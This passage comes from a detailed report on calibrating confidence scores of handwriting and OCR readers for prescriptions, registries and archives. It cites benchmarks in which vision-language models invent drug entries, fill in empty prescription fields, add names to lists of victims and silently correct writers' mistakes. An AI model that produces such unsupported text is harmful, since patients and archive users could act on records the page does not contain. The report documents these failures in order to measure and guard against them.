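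The result depends on where the bins begin and end, and a very accurate reader can have a low ECE without useful scores, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out. A reader that scores every field at 0.99 and gets 98 percent right has an ECE of 0.01. Scores that are too high and too low can also cancel out within a bin. Suppose a bin with an average score of 0.90 contains 50 drug names, 49 of them right, and 50 doses, 41 of them right. The bin has no gap because 90 of its 100 readings are right, even though only 82 percent of the doses are. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends reporting calibration separately for critical fields and for each category of document, and measuring it for the unit that people act on, which for a prescription would be the whole dose rather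 than its individual characters.

*Barnamala* (2026) describes a small recogniser for single handwritten characters in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali. Its ECE was between 0.13 and 0.16 in every configuration. Most of that error probably comes from scores that are too low, because overconfidence can't add more to the ECE than the share of readings that are wrong, and recognisers now get nearly all of the benchmark used right. Even so, the recogniser gave high scores to wrong answers on the same 11 images each time its developers retrained it.

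### Calibrated and useless

Suppose another reader also gets 876 of the 1,000 fields right but gives every field a score of 0.876. Its ECE is zero, so by that measure it is perfectly calibrated. But its scores don't help a checker choose which fields to check, because any threshold marks either all the fields or none.

The Brier score penalises this fault as well as poor calibration. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct reading and 0 for a wrong one:

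Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (scoreᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

The reader with identical scores gets 0.109, where lower is better. If every reading has the average score of its row, the overconfident reader in the table gets 0.093, which is better despite its worse ECE. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports both measures for this reason. On AUROC, which measures only the ranking, the reader with identical scores gets 0.50 and the overconfident one 0.77. The pharmacy should choose the overconfident reader, because it can correct the scores afterwards but can't rank readings that all have the same score.

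### Dividing by a temperature

The most common correction is temperature scaling. Just before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a raw number called a logit for each possible character. It normally exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number T:

pᵢ = e^(xᵢ/T) / Σ e^(xⱼ/T)

Here xᵢ is the logit of character i, and the sum runs over all characters. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. When there are only two options, the new odds are the T-th root of the old odds. A score of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1, so with T = 2 the odds become √19 to 1, or about 4.4 to 1, and the score drops to 0.81. A score of 0.60 drops only to 0.55. Developers choose T by trying several values on held-out pages, which have known correct text and weren't used to train the network.

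The best test on handwriting is in *Improving Automatic Text Recognition with Language Models in the PyLaia Open-Source Library* (Tarride, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), which used twelve collections, eleven of them handwritten. PyLaia is a line reader that uses CTC and is available on the transcription platform Transkribus. Most of its scores fell between 0.97 and 0.99, although it got more than 7 percent of characters wrong on eight of the collections. For each collection, the researchers tried temperatures from 1 to 6 in steps of 0.5 and kept the best. They then measured the linear correlation between a line's score and the share of its characters that were right, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. The table gives six of the twelve results.

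| Collection | Best T | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan marriage records by a single writer | 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Council minutes from Belfort, 1790 to 1946 | 4.0 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Norwegian letters and diaries | 2.0 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Paris census of 1926 | 2.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Modern French administrative letters | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Medieval Latin charters and legal acts | 2.0 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

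The correlation rose on all twelve collections, but least on the medieval charters, the collection most like a register of deeds. A fixed T of 2 worked nearly as well as the best value. On the Belfort minutes, for example, it gave a correlation of 0.74 instead of 0.78.

A high correlation doesn't prove that the scores are calibrated. If every score were half the true accuracy, the correlation would be perfect, but a score of 0.45 would mean 90 percent accuracy. Tarride and colleagues don't report an expected calibration error (ECE), so it is unclear whether a score of 0.90 from the scaled reader means 90 percent accuracy.

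They also write that scaling leaves the ranking unchanged. This is true of the candidates for a single character, so the transcription stays the same, but the ranking of whole lines can change because a line's score is an average. Suppose line A has two characters scored at 0.99 and 0.60, and line B has two scored at 0.80. Line B ranks slightly higher, with 0.80 against 0.795. With T = 2 and two candidates for each character, line A ranks higher, with 0.73 against 0.67. Still, temperature scaling mainly corrects the number on the screen. A checker who reviews the lowest-scored tenth of the readings should see largely the same ones before and after.

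### Separate curves for field types and engines

Temperature scaling requires the probabilities of the competing characters, which some products don't return. Other methods need only the final score and a set of checked readings, and *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) works through three of them. Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of correct readings in its bin, so the pharmacy would display 0.84 instead of 0.92. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down as the score rises. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters, a and b:

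new score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·z + b)), where z = ln(score / (1 − score))

A developer can fit a separate curve for each type of field. For one group of decisions in the same paper, a was 0.25 and b was −0.45, which turns a score of 0.95 into 0.57. If doses needed a curve like that and drug names needed none, a single curve for both would leave the scores for doses too high and make those for drug names too low. Field type was among the ten most useful inputs to the classifier in Kumar's invoice experiment, which suggests that such differences exist.

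Splitting the data leaves fewer readings for each curve. The histogram method in the paper requires at least ten readings per bin, and in a bin of ten, one error moves the displayed score by ten points. The paper's isotonic regression has no minimum, so it can fit chance patterns in a tiny group. Kumar cut the ECE by 89 percent on a new kind of document, shop receipts, with about 165 checked fields. That was enough for one correction covering all field types, but a hospital that divided the same number among ten types would have about 16 fields per curve.

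Different recognition engines need separate curves for the same reason. In *Bridging the data latency gap*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two free OCR programs, EasyOCR and Tesseract, to extract a printed cancer risk score from 675 scanned laboratory reports. EasyOCR's confidence scores run from 0 to 1 and Tesseract's from 0 to 100, and the researchers analysed them separately because they aren't comparable.

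| Engine | Correct readings, median (middle half) | Wrong or missing readings, median (middle half) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 83.5 (76 to 90) | 45.0 (22 to 68.25) | 0.90 |
| EasyOCR | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.00) | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.79) | 0.92 |

Dividing Tesseract's scores by 100 doesn't solve the problem. With a shared threshold of 0.90, about three quarters of Tesseract's correct readings would carry a mark, but fewer than a quarter of EasyOCR's would. Yet the two engines are about equally good at ranking their readings. (The AUROC values are somewhat flattering, because Luo and colleagues gave a score of 0 whenever an engine returned nothing, and software can detect an empty result without any score.)

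*Evaluation of HTR models without Ground Truth Material* (2022) concludes that how far one can trust a handwriting reader's confidence scores depends strongly on the model. Scores can still be useful for comparing large batches. In *How Scalable is Quality Assessment of Text Recognition?*, Bubula, Baierer and colleagues (2025) found that word scores from several engines were a useful indicator of word error rates, and they assessed almost five million historical pages using a mixture of scores and checked transcriptions. But before two engines can share a threshold on individual fields, someone has to calibrate each of them against checked readings. A vendor's update can change the scale, so the calibration needs repeating when the version changes.

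### Calibrating whole sequences during training

Ordinary training pushes a handwriting recognition model to give the correct text all the probability and every other text none. For an image of "Lot 11", this means treating "Lot 17" as no more plausible than "Lot 94". In *Perception and Semantic Aware Regularization for Sequential Confidence Calibration*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2023) argue that this makes models overconfident, and they change the training so that similar texts keep some probability.

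For each training image, their method collects two kinds of similar text. A CTC reader, which relies mainly on shapes, proposes texts that look like the image. A language model proposes texts that resemble the true one and are common in the language. The training objective then becomes

loss = L(true text) + α × f(p) × Σ L(similar text)

where L is the usual penalty for giving a text a low probability, α sets the overall strength, and p is the probability that the network currently gives the true text. The factor f(p) = 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − p)² makes the correction stronger for difficult images. It is about 0.012 when p is 0.95 and about 0.50 when p is 0.30.

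The method was tested on photographs of signs and other public text, and a reading counted as correct only if the whole sequence was right. For one model, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 3.88 to 0.36 percentage points, and accuracy rose from 85.5 to 86.5 percent. For a CTC model, the ECE fell from 2.73 to 0.47 points. In Mandarin speech recognition, it fell from 22.75 to 2.21 points, but accuracy also fell by about one and a half points.

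Label smoothing, a simpler method that spreads a little probability evenly over all the wrong characters, achieved a good part of the first gain. It brought that reader's ECE down to 1.59 points, though accuracy also fell by more than a point. Peng and colleagues didn't test handwriting. A hospital or registry that buys a finished reader usually can't retrain it, but it can ask the vendor whether calibration was part of the training.

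### What a statistical guarantee covers

A calibration curve is an estimate and can be wrong. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that guarantee how often a list of possible readings will include the true text. In an invented example, a registry takes 99 checked fields and notes the probability the reader gave to the true text of each. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and finds that the 90th is 0.08. For every new field, the software lists all readings with a probability of at least 0.08. If the new field comes from the same source as the other 99, its true text is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the list includes it at least 90 percent of the time. For the faint "0.5" in the three-slice example, the list would contain both "05" and "0.5".

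The 90 percent is an average over all fields, so the list could contain the true text for 99 percent of buyers' names but only 60 percent of lot numbers.

Selective risk control applies similar reasoning to a choice between accepting a reading and sending it to a person. The aim is to keep the error rate among accepted fields below a limit, α. A common rule takes the lowest threshold for which

(1 + errors among accepted fields) / (1 + accepted fields) ≤ α

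on the checked batch. If 500 fields score above a threshold and three are wrong, the result is 4/501, or 0.8 percent, which meets a limit of 1 percent. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) describes a system for financial documents that works along these lines. It combines several signals into a calibrated probability for each field and then accepts fields automatically up to a set error limit.

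*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) tests how well such guarantees hold. Gurram had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 extract 13,859 fields from 800 receipts, using OCR text rather than the images. The model extracted 49 percent of the fields correctly. Gurram set a 10 percent limit on errors among accepted fields and repeatedly split the receipts in half, using one half for calibration and the other for testing.

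The common rule failed for three reasons. First, fields on the same receipt tend to go wrong together, so a batch of fields contained only about half as much evidence as its size suggested. With that problem alone, the error rate averaged 10.5 percent and exceeded the limit in half of the splits. Second, fitting a complex confidence score and choosing the threshold on the same fields was worse, with an error rate of 12.7 percent and the limit exceeded in 95 percent of splits. Third, a threshold has to accept all the fields with the same score or none of them. Such ties are a particular problem for stated confidence, since another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, used only 13 different values.

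Gurram brought the average error rate below the limit by fitting the score on some receipts and choosing the threshold on others, and also tried stricter procedures.

| Guarantee | Fields accepted | Errors among them | Splits above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error rate is at most 10% on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| It is at most 10% with 90% certainty, if fields err independently | 17.1% | 6.8% | 3% |
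| As above, allowing for fields that err together | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| The average error rate per receipt is at most 10% with 90% certainty | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Part of the drop after the top row comes from a weaker confidence score, so the table doesn't show how much comes from requiring greater certainty. The guarantee in the top row holds only on average, and a single hospital has about an even chance of ending up above the limit. The procedure in the bottom row makes the most realistic assumption, but it accepted nothing in nearly half the splits.

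Three people then rechecked 149 accepted fields from a version of the top-row procedure and found two errors, or 1.3 percent. Gurram explains the difference by saying that the automatic grading was too harsh, since 21 percent of the readings it marked wrong were correct. If that correction applied evenly, it would lower the 9.6 percent only to about 7.6 percent, so it can't account for the whole difference.

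He also found that separate thresholds for groups of fields helped when the confidence score was weak, but reduced the share of fields the software could accept when the score already used field type as an input. Moving field type out of the score and into separate thresholds cut that share from 32.6 to 25.0 percent. A team that can train its own score should probably add field type to it before trying separate thresholds.

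### A new writer, form or scanner

All these guarantees assume that if new fields were shuffled together with the checked ones, no one could tell which was which. Statisticians call this exchangeability. Suppose a hospital calibrates its reader on charts by thirty nurses, then hires an agency nurse who writes 1 with a long upstroke. The reader reads it as a 7, with a score of 0.97. None of the checked fields contained such a 1, so the threshold doesn't account for it. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the ranking argument fails here because the new field is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking.

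Such shifts affect handwriting readers. In *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Time-Series Classification for Online Handwriting Recognition with Domain Shift* (2022), models trained only on right-handed writers were overconfident on left-handed ones. Those models followed the movement of a pen, so the result may not carry over exactly to scanned pages. In *On the Generalization of Handwritten Text Recognition Models*, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2024) studied 336 cases in which a reader was tested on a collection unlike its training data. Differences in the text itself affected the errors most, followed by differences in appearance. A reader trained on letters may therefore make more errors on deeds even when the handwriting is similar. The two researchers could predict a reader's error on unfamiliar material to within 10 percentage points in 70 percent of cases, which is useful for deciding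 whether to try a reader but much too coarse for a limit of 1 percent.

Poor images can do as much damage. When Peng and colleagues blurred their test photographs, the accuracy of the model trained in the usual way fell from 85.5 to 42.1 percent and its ECE rose from 3.88 to 19.10 points. Their own training method kept the ECE at 2.45 points, although accuracy was just as low. They note that corrections applied after training tend to fail under such changes, because developers fit them on held-out data from before the change.

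Milder changes to the images may have little effect on coverage. *Proof-of-Perception* (2026) aimed for 90 percent coverage on text in photographs and achieved 90.7 percent. With changed fonts, added clutter or a three-degree tilt, coverage stayed between 89.9 and 90.3 percent. Its developers credit the variety of their calibration examples.

An organisation that knows how its documents have changed can partly correct for the change. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to the checked fields that resemble the new ones. If faint carbon copies rise from 10 to 40 percent of a registry's intake, each faint field in the calibration set counts four times as much, and each clear one counts two thirds as much. This works only if the registry can estimate the new proportions, and only if a faint page is as hard to read as before. Weighting cannot help with a form that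 is absent from the calibration set. It is safest to treat the reader's scores on that form as uncalibrated until someone has checked a sample of it.

### When the score moves and the answer doesn't

Someone who scans the same prescription twice may get the same reading with different scores. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, showed that small, deliberate changes to an image can shift a model's confidence so far that it ranks wrong answers above right ones, without changing any answer. This is a worst case, because scanner noise isn't designed to mislead, but it shows that the score can change independently of the text.

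Stated confidence can also fail to change when it should. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), users could get models to abandon correct answers by repeating an assertion, but no model's average stated confidence moved by more than 0.079. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied the reasoning that came before a model's stated confidence. Varying the part that described the image left the confidence almost unchanged in about 64 to 73 percent of cases, and in 70 to 79 percent after training meant to improve calibration. If stated confidence barely depends on how the model describes the image, it is a poor guide to whether the model has read the image correctly.

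An answer that changes when the image is slightly altered can also serve as a warning. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested a small vision-language model on multiple-choice questions and found that slight shifts or crops changed its answer at least once for 16 to 17 percent of images. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, used such changes to decide which readings to accept. Their software reads a word five times, once as it is and four times slightly shifted, cropped or rescaled. It discards outputs that are implausibly long for the image, then accepts the most common reading if at least half of the remaining outputs match it and the others are close.

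With one model and 3,000 images of words in photographs, the five-view test accepted 89.5 percent of readings. Only 0.3 per thousand of these were catastrophic, meaning they contained at least twice as many errors as the true word had characters. A threshold on the model's token probabilities accepted a similar share, but 19.6 per thousand of those were catastrophic. However, only 76.7 percent of the readings that passed the five-view test were exactly right. The test is good at stopping runaway text, but it would not catch a decimal point that is missing from all five views. It also takes 4.5 times as long as a single reading and has no formal guarantee.

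### How many checked fields does a claim need?

A vendor may say that fewer than one in 1,000 readings above a certain score are wrong. Suppose a registry checks n such readings and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p for which that chance is 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. With 300 error-free fields, the registry can say only that the error rate is probably below 1 percent. It needs about 3,000 error-free fields to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. Kumar's 165 fields were enough to improve his scores a great deal, but even if all of them had been right, they couldn't have shown an error rate below 1.8 percent.

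The requirement rises if the batch contains any errors. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) uses the exact formula for this case, the Clopper–Pearson bound, which reduces to the 3/n rule when there are no errors.

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Fields needed to show fewer than 1 error in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |
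| 3 | 7.8/n | about 7,800 |

Only fields above the threshold count. In the pharmacy's table, 70 percent of fields score at least 0.95, so the pharmacy would have to check about 4,300 fields to get 3,000 that count. To make the claim separately for doses and for dates, it would need 3,000 of each. If errors cluster on pages as they did on Gurram's receipts, these sample sizes roughly double.

The accuracy of the reference transcription must also exceed the accuracy being claimed. In the pooled studies by Garza and colleagues, double entry left errors in 0.14 percent of fields, which would mean about four mistakes in a reference of 3,000 fields. Whoever runs the test therefore has to check the image wherever the machine's reading and the reference differ, because the typists may have made the mistake.

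## Which errors does the machine make with high confidence?

A handwriting recognition model trained on a great deal of text learns which words are likely, and it can choose a likely word over the one on the page. It can misread the name of a rare drug as that of a common one, or an unusual surname as a familiar one. The error looks right because it is a real word that fits the context, and its confidence score can be well above the threshold.

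### How a common drug replaces a rare one

Suppose a doctor writes "primidone", a drug for epilepsy, and the scrawl could also pass for "prednisone", a common steroid. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two readings A and B:

odds of A over B = (fit of A to the image / fit of B) × (frequency of A / frequency of B)

In this invented case, the ink fits "primidone" five times as well as "prednisone", but "prednisone" is 100 times as frequent in the training text. The odds for prednisone are 1/5 × 100, or 20 to 1, which gives a score of about 0.95. Because this is above the pharmacy's threshold of 0.90, the wrong drug appears without a mark to show doubt. A neural network doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but training it to predict text from images also pushes its probabilities toward more frequent words.

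The score of 0.95 may be well calibrated. If the pharmacy dispenses prednisone 100 times as often as primidone, then 20 of every 21 prescriptions that look like this one are for prednisone, and the other is for primidone. Every error therefore affects a patient on primidone. The machine can pass a calibration test on all drugs together while its errors fall mostly on people who take rare ones. At an epilepsy clinic that prescribes the two drugs equally often, the machine would still read these prescriptions as "prednisone" with a score of 0.95, but it would be wrong five times in six.

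### Rewriting words that are perfectly legible

Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured how often this happens when the text is clearly legible. The Amazon researchers took ordinary web text, altered about 5 percent of the characters on each page, and printed it cleanly. They shuffled the inner letters of some words ("standard" became "sdanartd"), swapped letters for lookalikes ("stsndord"), or replaced whole words with random letters. A correct transcription had to reproduce the altered text. They tested 15 systems on 1,455 pages in English, Chinese and Korean, and asked the general-purpose models only to extract all the text.

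On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate by at most 0.72 percentage points for two conventional OCR programs, but by up to 3.42 points for vision-language models built for OCR and up to 6.90 points for general-purpose ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the exception among the general-purpose models, with an increase of at most 0.23 points, so an OCR system built on a language model doesn't necessarily rewrite the text.

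The table shows how shuffling letters affected four of the systems. The last column gives the share of errors on altered words in which the system restored the original word.

| System | Errors on unaltered pages | Errors on altered words | Errors on the other words of altered pages | Errors that restored the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35% | 0.60% | 0.41% | 0% |
| Tesseract | 0.40% | 0.69% | 0.57% | 0% |
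| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.35% | 3.00% | 2.18% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.40% | 3.95% | 2.93% | 31% |

Lee and colleagues describe the last column as the share of altered words that a model rewrote. It must be a share of the errors, because its categories do not include correct transcriptions. Multiplying it by the error rate on altered words gives the share of altered words that each model rewrote, which is about 0.8 percent for Qwen3.5 and just under 5 percent for the highest of the 15 systems.

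More surprisingly, on pages with shuffled words, Qwen3-VL made seven times as many errors on the unaltered words. A chart full of odd abbreviations might also cause errors in the plain words around them. Accuracy on clean text doesn't predict this effect, since Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 had the same error rate on unaltered pages.

Short words were the most vulnerable. In a further test, Qwen3-VL read one highlighted word on each page. It restored the original for 4.9 percent of the shuffled words and 6.0 percent of those with lookalike letters, but never for random letters, which resemble no real word. Of the 20 shuffled words it restored, 18 had four to six letters and two had seven. It restored none of the 138 longer ones. Nineteen of the 20 were also in the quarter of words whose final internal representation in the model changed least after shuffling. Many surnames and brand names are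 short enough to be at risk of the same error.

Telling two Qwen models to transcribe everything exactly and correct nothing cut the extra errors by 30 to 48 percent, but more than half remained. The same instruction raised the word error rate on unaltered pages from 0.29 to 0.66 percent in one model and from 0.25 to 0.34 percent in the other.

These pages were printed, and the researchers altered only words made of letters, so we can conclude little from the results about doses or lot numbers. Handwriting should make rewriting more common, because unclear ink gives the model less evidence against the more likely word. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (Guo, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) shows that rewriting does occur with handwriting. Its samples include student compositions and mathematics papers, and its reference transcriptions keep the writers' own mistakes. In the paper's examples, two large models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B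 and InternVL3-78B, output the corrected version instead of what the student had written. Correcting a trial form or a court paper in this way would alter the record, because the writer's mistakes are part of it.

### A misread shape or invented text?

Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, distinguish recognition errors from hallucinations. If faded ink makes an "e" look like a "c" and the machine outputs "c", that is a recognition error. A hallucination is plausible language that the image contradicts or does not support.

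In handwriting, it is often hard to separate misread shapes from invented text. If a model reads the surname "Harmen" as "Harmon", the "e" may have looked like an "o", or the model may have favoured the more common name, or both. It is impossible to tell which from the output alone. However, a misread shape often produces a non-word such as "Warfarim", which a checker can notice even if it isn't marked as doubtful, whereas invented text reads smoothly.

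One study used 175 page images from microfilms of the Uruguayan dictatorship's archives, mostly typewritten, with some handwritten notes. Because the archive is sensitive, the researchers tested only systems they could run on their own machines, 17 in all. The vision-language models did best by the usual measure. Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had a median character error rate of 1.72 percent, compared with 5.74 percent for docTR, the best conventional program. But Qwen's average error rate was higher than docTR's, at 11.17 percent compared with 10.23 percent, because it failed badly on a few pages.

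Some of those failures were easy to see, such as missing passages or endless repetition. Others barely affected the error rate. Several models added names to lists of people, even where the typing was clear. Some replaced one person or country with another, mostly in legible text. People use the archive to identify victims of the dictatorship, so an added name could do more harm than a page of misspellings.

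The researchers told the models to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable and not to invent missing text, but most models produced plausible words even when a region contained no recoverable writing. Different models produced different words for the same region, which suggests that the words came from the models' training and not from the image. The models also corrected the typists' spelling inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected "avejas" (for "abejas", bees) but left "permamentes" as it was, so a user can't assume either that the model has kept the original spelling or that it has modernised it.

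Gardella and colleagues give examples of these failures but no counts. They suggest checking whether invented text tends to have lower token probabilities than correct text, which would let software filter it out, but they didn't test this.

### How many errors have high scores?

Sarawgi and colleagues measured the share of errors made with high confidence in machine readings of handwritten Old Nepali manuscripts. They flagged a token when the second most probable candidate had more than 0.034 times the probability of the first. They chose this threshold because it best balanced finding errors against avoiding false alarms.

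Their reader got 941 tokens wrong, and the rule flagged 236 of them, or 25 percent, slightly less than the 27 percent in their summary. The right token was among the top three candidates for 127 of those flagged errors, which is only 13 percent of all the errors.

The rule is sensitive, but it missed the other 705 errors. In each of them, the model gave the wrong token at least 29 times the probability of any other. These errors would all get 0.966 or more on Mor and Wolf's ratio score. A more sensitive rule would catch more of them, but 64 percent of the tokens flagged by the existing rule were already correct.

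Some of these confident errors come from misread shapes rather than expectations about language. Many of the reader's mistakes confused characters that look alike in the manuscripts, which Sarawgi and colleagues take as a sign that the reader wasn't hallucinating. This result comes from one reader trained on a small collection, so the share of such mistakes may be different for a hospital's software.

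### Invented entries on real prescriptions

*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how current models read medical handwriting. All nine researchers work for Zstate AI, the company that collected the prescriptions, wrote the reference transcriptions and built the scoring software. Zstate AI made none of the models tested, but no independent researchers have yet repeated the work.

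The study used 200 handwritten prescriptions from outpatient clinics in India, with anything that identified the patients removed. Each model received an image and a list of fields to fill in, such as the drug name, how often to take it, and the diagnosis. Two people independently transcribed every prescription and agreed on 96 percent of the answers. A third person settled the rest. The annotators also labelled each field as clear, partial, blurred or not visible. "Partial" and "blurred" mean the writing was difficult but a person could still read it, and "not visible" means there was nothing to transcribe.

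Four models each read every prescription three times, producing 2,400 readings. The benchmark reports four groups of results instead of one overall score, so that an invented drug doesn't count the same as a misspelt clinic address.

Correctness combines precision (the credit a model earns divided by the number of fields it fills in) with recall (the same credit divided by the number of fields that have a value):

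F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a prescription has ten values and a model fills in eight fields, six of them correctly, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.60 and F is 0.67.

Hallucination counts entries that the page doesn't support, in three tiers of severity. Medicines are the most serious tier, followed by other clinical details such as diagnoses, then administrative details. Engagement measures whether a model fills in the fields that contain writing and leaves the empty ones blank. Robustness compares a model's results on difficult and clear handwriting.

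| Model | Correctness, all fields | Correctness, medicines only | Medicine fabrications per reading | Empty fields filled in | Difficult fields left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 68.1% | 57.8% | 1.00 | 7.4% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 67.0% | 55.1% | 0.88 | 17.1% | 19.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 64.5% | 49.5% | 0.74 | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 61.7% | 47.1% | 0.92 | 20.7% | 19.9% |

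The medicine scores look worse partly because a near miss in a medicine field earns nothing, while a near miss elsewhere earns partial credit. Even so, none of these models could fill in a pharmacy's database without a person checking every prescription. Even the steadiest model, GPT-5.6, varied from one reading to the next, scoring between 23 and 98 percent.

The column of medicine fabrications combines invented drugs with wrong active ingredients for real drugs, and Somil and colleagues report that most of the fabrications were wrong ingredients. The models therefore invented fewer than about 44 drugs per 100 readings on average, though the paper doesn't give the exact number. Indian prescriptions usually give only a brand name, so the model had to supply the ingredient from memory. Somil and colleagues attribute these errors to gaps in pharmacological knowledge, although a misread brand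 name could also lead to a wrong ingredient. A pharmacy can avoid much of the problem by looking up the ingredient in a drug database after the checker has confirmed the brand, instead of asking the model for it.

Filling in empty fields is a separate danger. Claude Opus 5 put a value in about one empty field in five and GPT-5.6 in about one in 13. The checker has no handwriting to compare with an invented allergy or diagnosis, and has to notice that the space on the page is empty. The labels have no category for illegible writing, so the benchmark can't measure how often the models guess at it.

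When the models attempted a difficult field, they earned between 58 and 63 percent of the available credit, compared with 73 to 79 percent on clear fields. The benchmark scores a blank in a difficult field the same as a wrong answer, since a person could read the field. That makes sense for measuring reading ability, but in a pharmacy with a checker, a blank dose is much safer than a wrong one because the checker can see that it is missing.

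Blanks are a poor guide to where the handwriting is difficult. The models left difficult fields blank 1.6 to 2 times as often as clear ones. But there were far more clear fields, so 85 to 87 percent of each model's blanks were in fields the annotators had found clear. Somil and colleagues didn't compare the errors with confidence scores, so it is unknown how many of the fabrications a confidence threshold would have caught.

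### Do models decline the readings they would get wrong?

When a model outputs nothing for a field or marks it as unreadable, the checker has to look at the image. This helps only if the model would otherwise have misread the field. To find out, a tester needs to make the model read the skipped fields too and grade its answers. The tester also needs to know what share of all the wrong readings fall in those fields, because a model can skip only the hopeless cases and still misread thousands of others.

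In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), most of them at ByteDance, trained a model not to guess at illegible characters. They blurred or covered parts of receipts, identity cards and other documents. The model had to transcribe clear characters as usual, transcribe partly hidden but recognisable ones and tag them as doubtful, and leave a space for any that nobody could recognise. If the "e" in "Beautiful" is partly hidden and the "ti" completely covered, it should output "Beau", a space and "ful", with the "e" tagged.

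They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on worked examples and then used reinforcement learning. The model produced several answers to each question, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was

reward = c₁ × unclear + c₂ × clear + c₃ × final

where the three terms measure how closely the output matches the correct unclear characters, clear characters and final text, and the c's are weights. Each match is 1 minus the number of character edits divided by the length of the longer text. A guess at a hidden decimal point therefore costs no more than a guess at a letter in a street name.

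The trained model averaged 58.1 percent on the test, and GPT-4o averaged 30.2 percent. On unclear characters, they scored 61.3 and 36.1 percent. Rewarding the model only for clear characters lowered its score on unclear ones to 44.2 percent, so training on unclear characters helped. The model's results on ordinary OCR tasks hardly changed.

The gap between the two models probably overstates the gain. GPT-4o scored only 22.8 percent even on clear characters, although it did nearly as well as the trained model on the ordinary tasks. Part of its low score may come from an answer format that the trained model had practised. The results table also gives identical numbers for the smallest and largest untrained Qwen2.5-VL models. This looks like a copying error, and it makes the starting point uncertain.

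The scores also don't separate correct refusals from unnecessary ones, so they can't show whether the blanks fell on characters the model would have got wrong. The damage was also artificial. As Lee and colleagues point out, hiding characters tests a different failure from altering them. A model that has learned to leave a blank where a letter is hidden may still change "Harmen" to "Harmon" when every letter is visible.

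Some models decline to transcribe difficult handwriting without special training to do so. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Urdu Nastaliq Handwriting Recognition* (Yaqoob, Azfar and Khan, 2026) tested several systems on 2,465 lines by 336 writers. Urdu's Nastaliq script is cursive and slopes diagonally, and its letters change shape according to their neighbours. Claude Sonnet 5 refused five lines, each time explaining in English that the handwriting was too hard to read, and refused them again on a second attempt. The researchers examined the five lines and found them unusually hard even for a fluent reader of Urdu.

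A second experiment in the same paper allows a rough check of whether the refused readings would have been wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 received the same images with Tesseract's poor transcription and an instruction to correct it, and it transcribed all five lines it had previously refused. The paper gives the model's average character error rate with and without these lines, which implies a rate of between 41 and 50 percent on the five, compared with about 26 percent on the rest. The model did read the refused lines worse than average, although five lines are very few and it now had another program's text to work from. Less reassuringly, a bad transcription and a different instruction were enough to stop the refusals.

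The refusals also covered almost none of the errors. On the 2,460 lines it transcribed, Claude Sonnet 5 got more than a quarter of the characters wrong on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite never refused and had a lower character error rate, 17 percent. InternVL3.5-8B produced fluent Urdu unrelated to the handwriting, with an error rate of 106 percent, which is worse than outputting nothing. If a registry had sent a clerk only the lines Claude Sonnet 5 refused, the clerk would have checked about one line in 500.

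## Which readings should be sent to a person?

Models decline so few of the readings they get wrong that an organisation has to choose for itself which ones a person checks. A check is worthwhile if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. Let p be the probability that a reading is right, h the harm a wrong one would do, c the checker's catch rate and k the cost of one check. The rule is then

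check the field if (1 − p) × h × c > k

Solving for p gives the threshold below which a field should go to a person:

threshold = 1 − k / (h × c)

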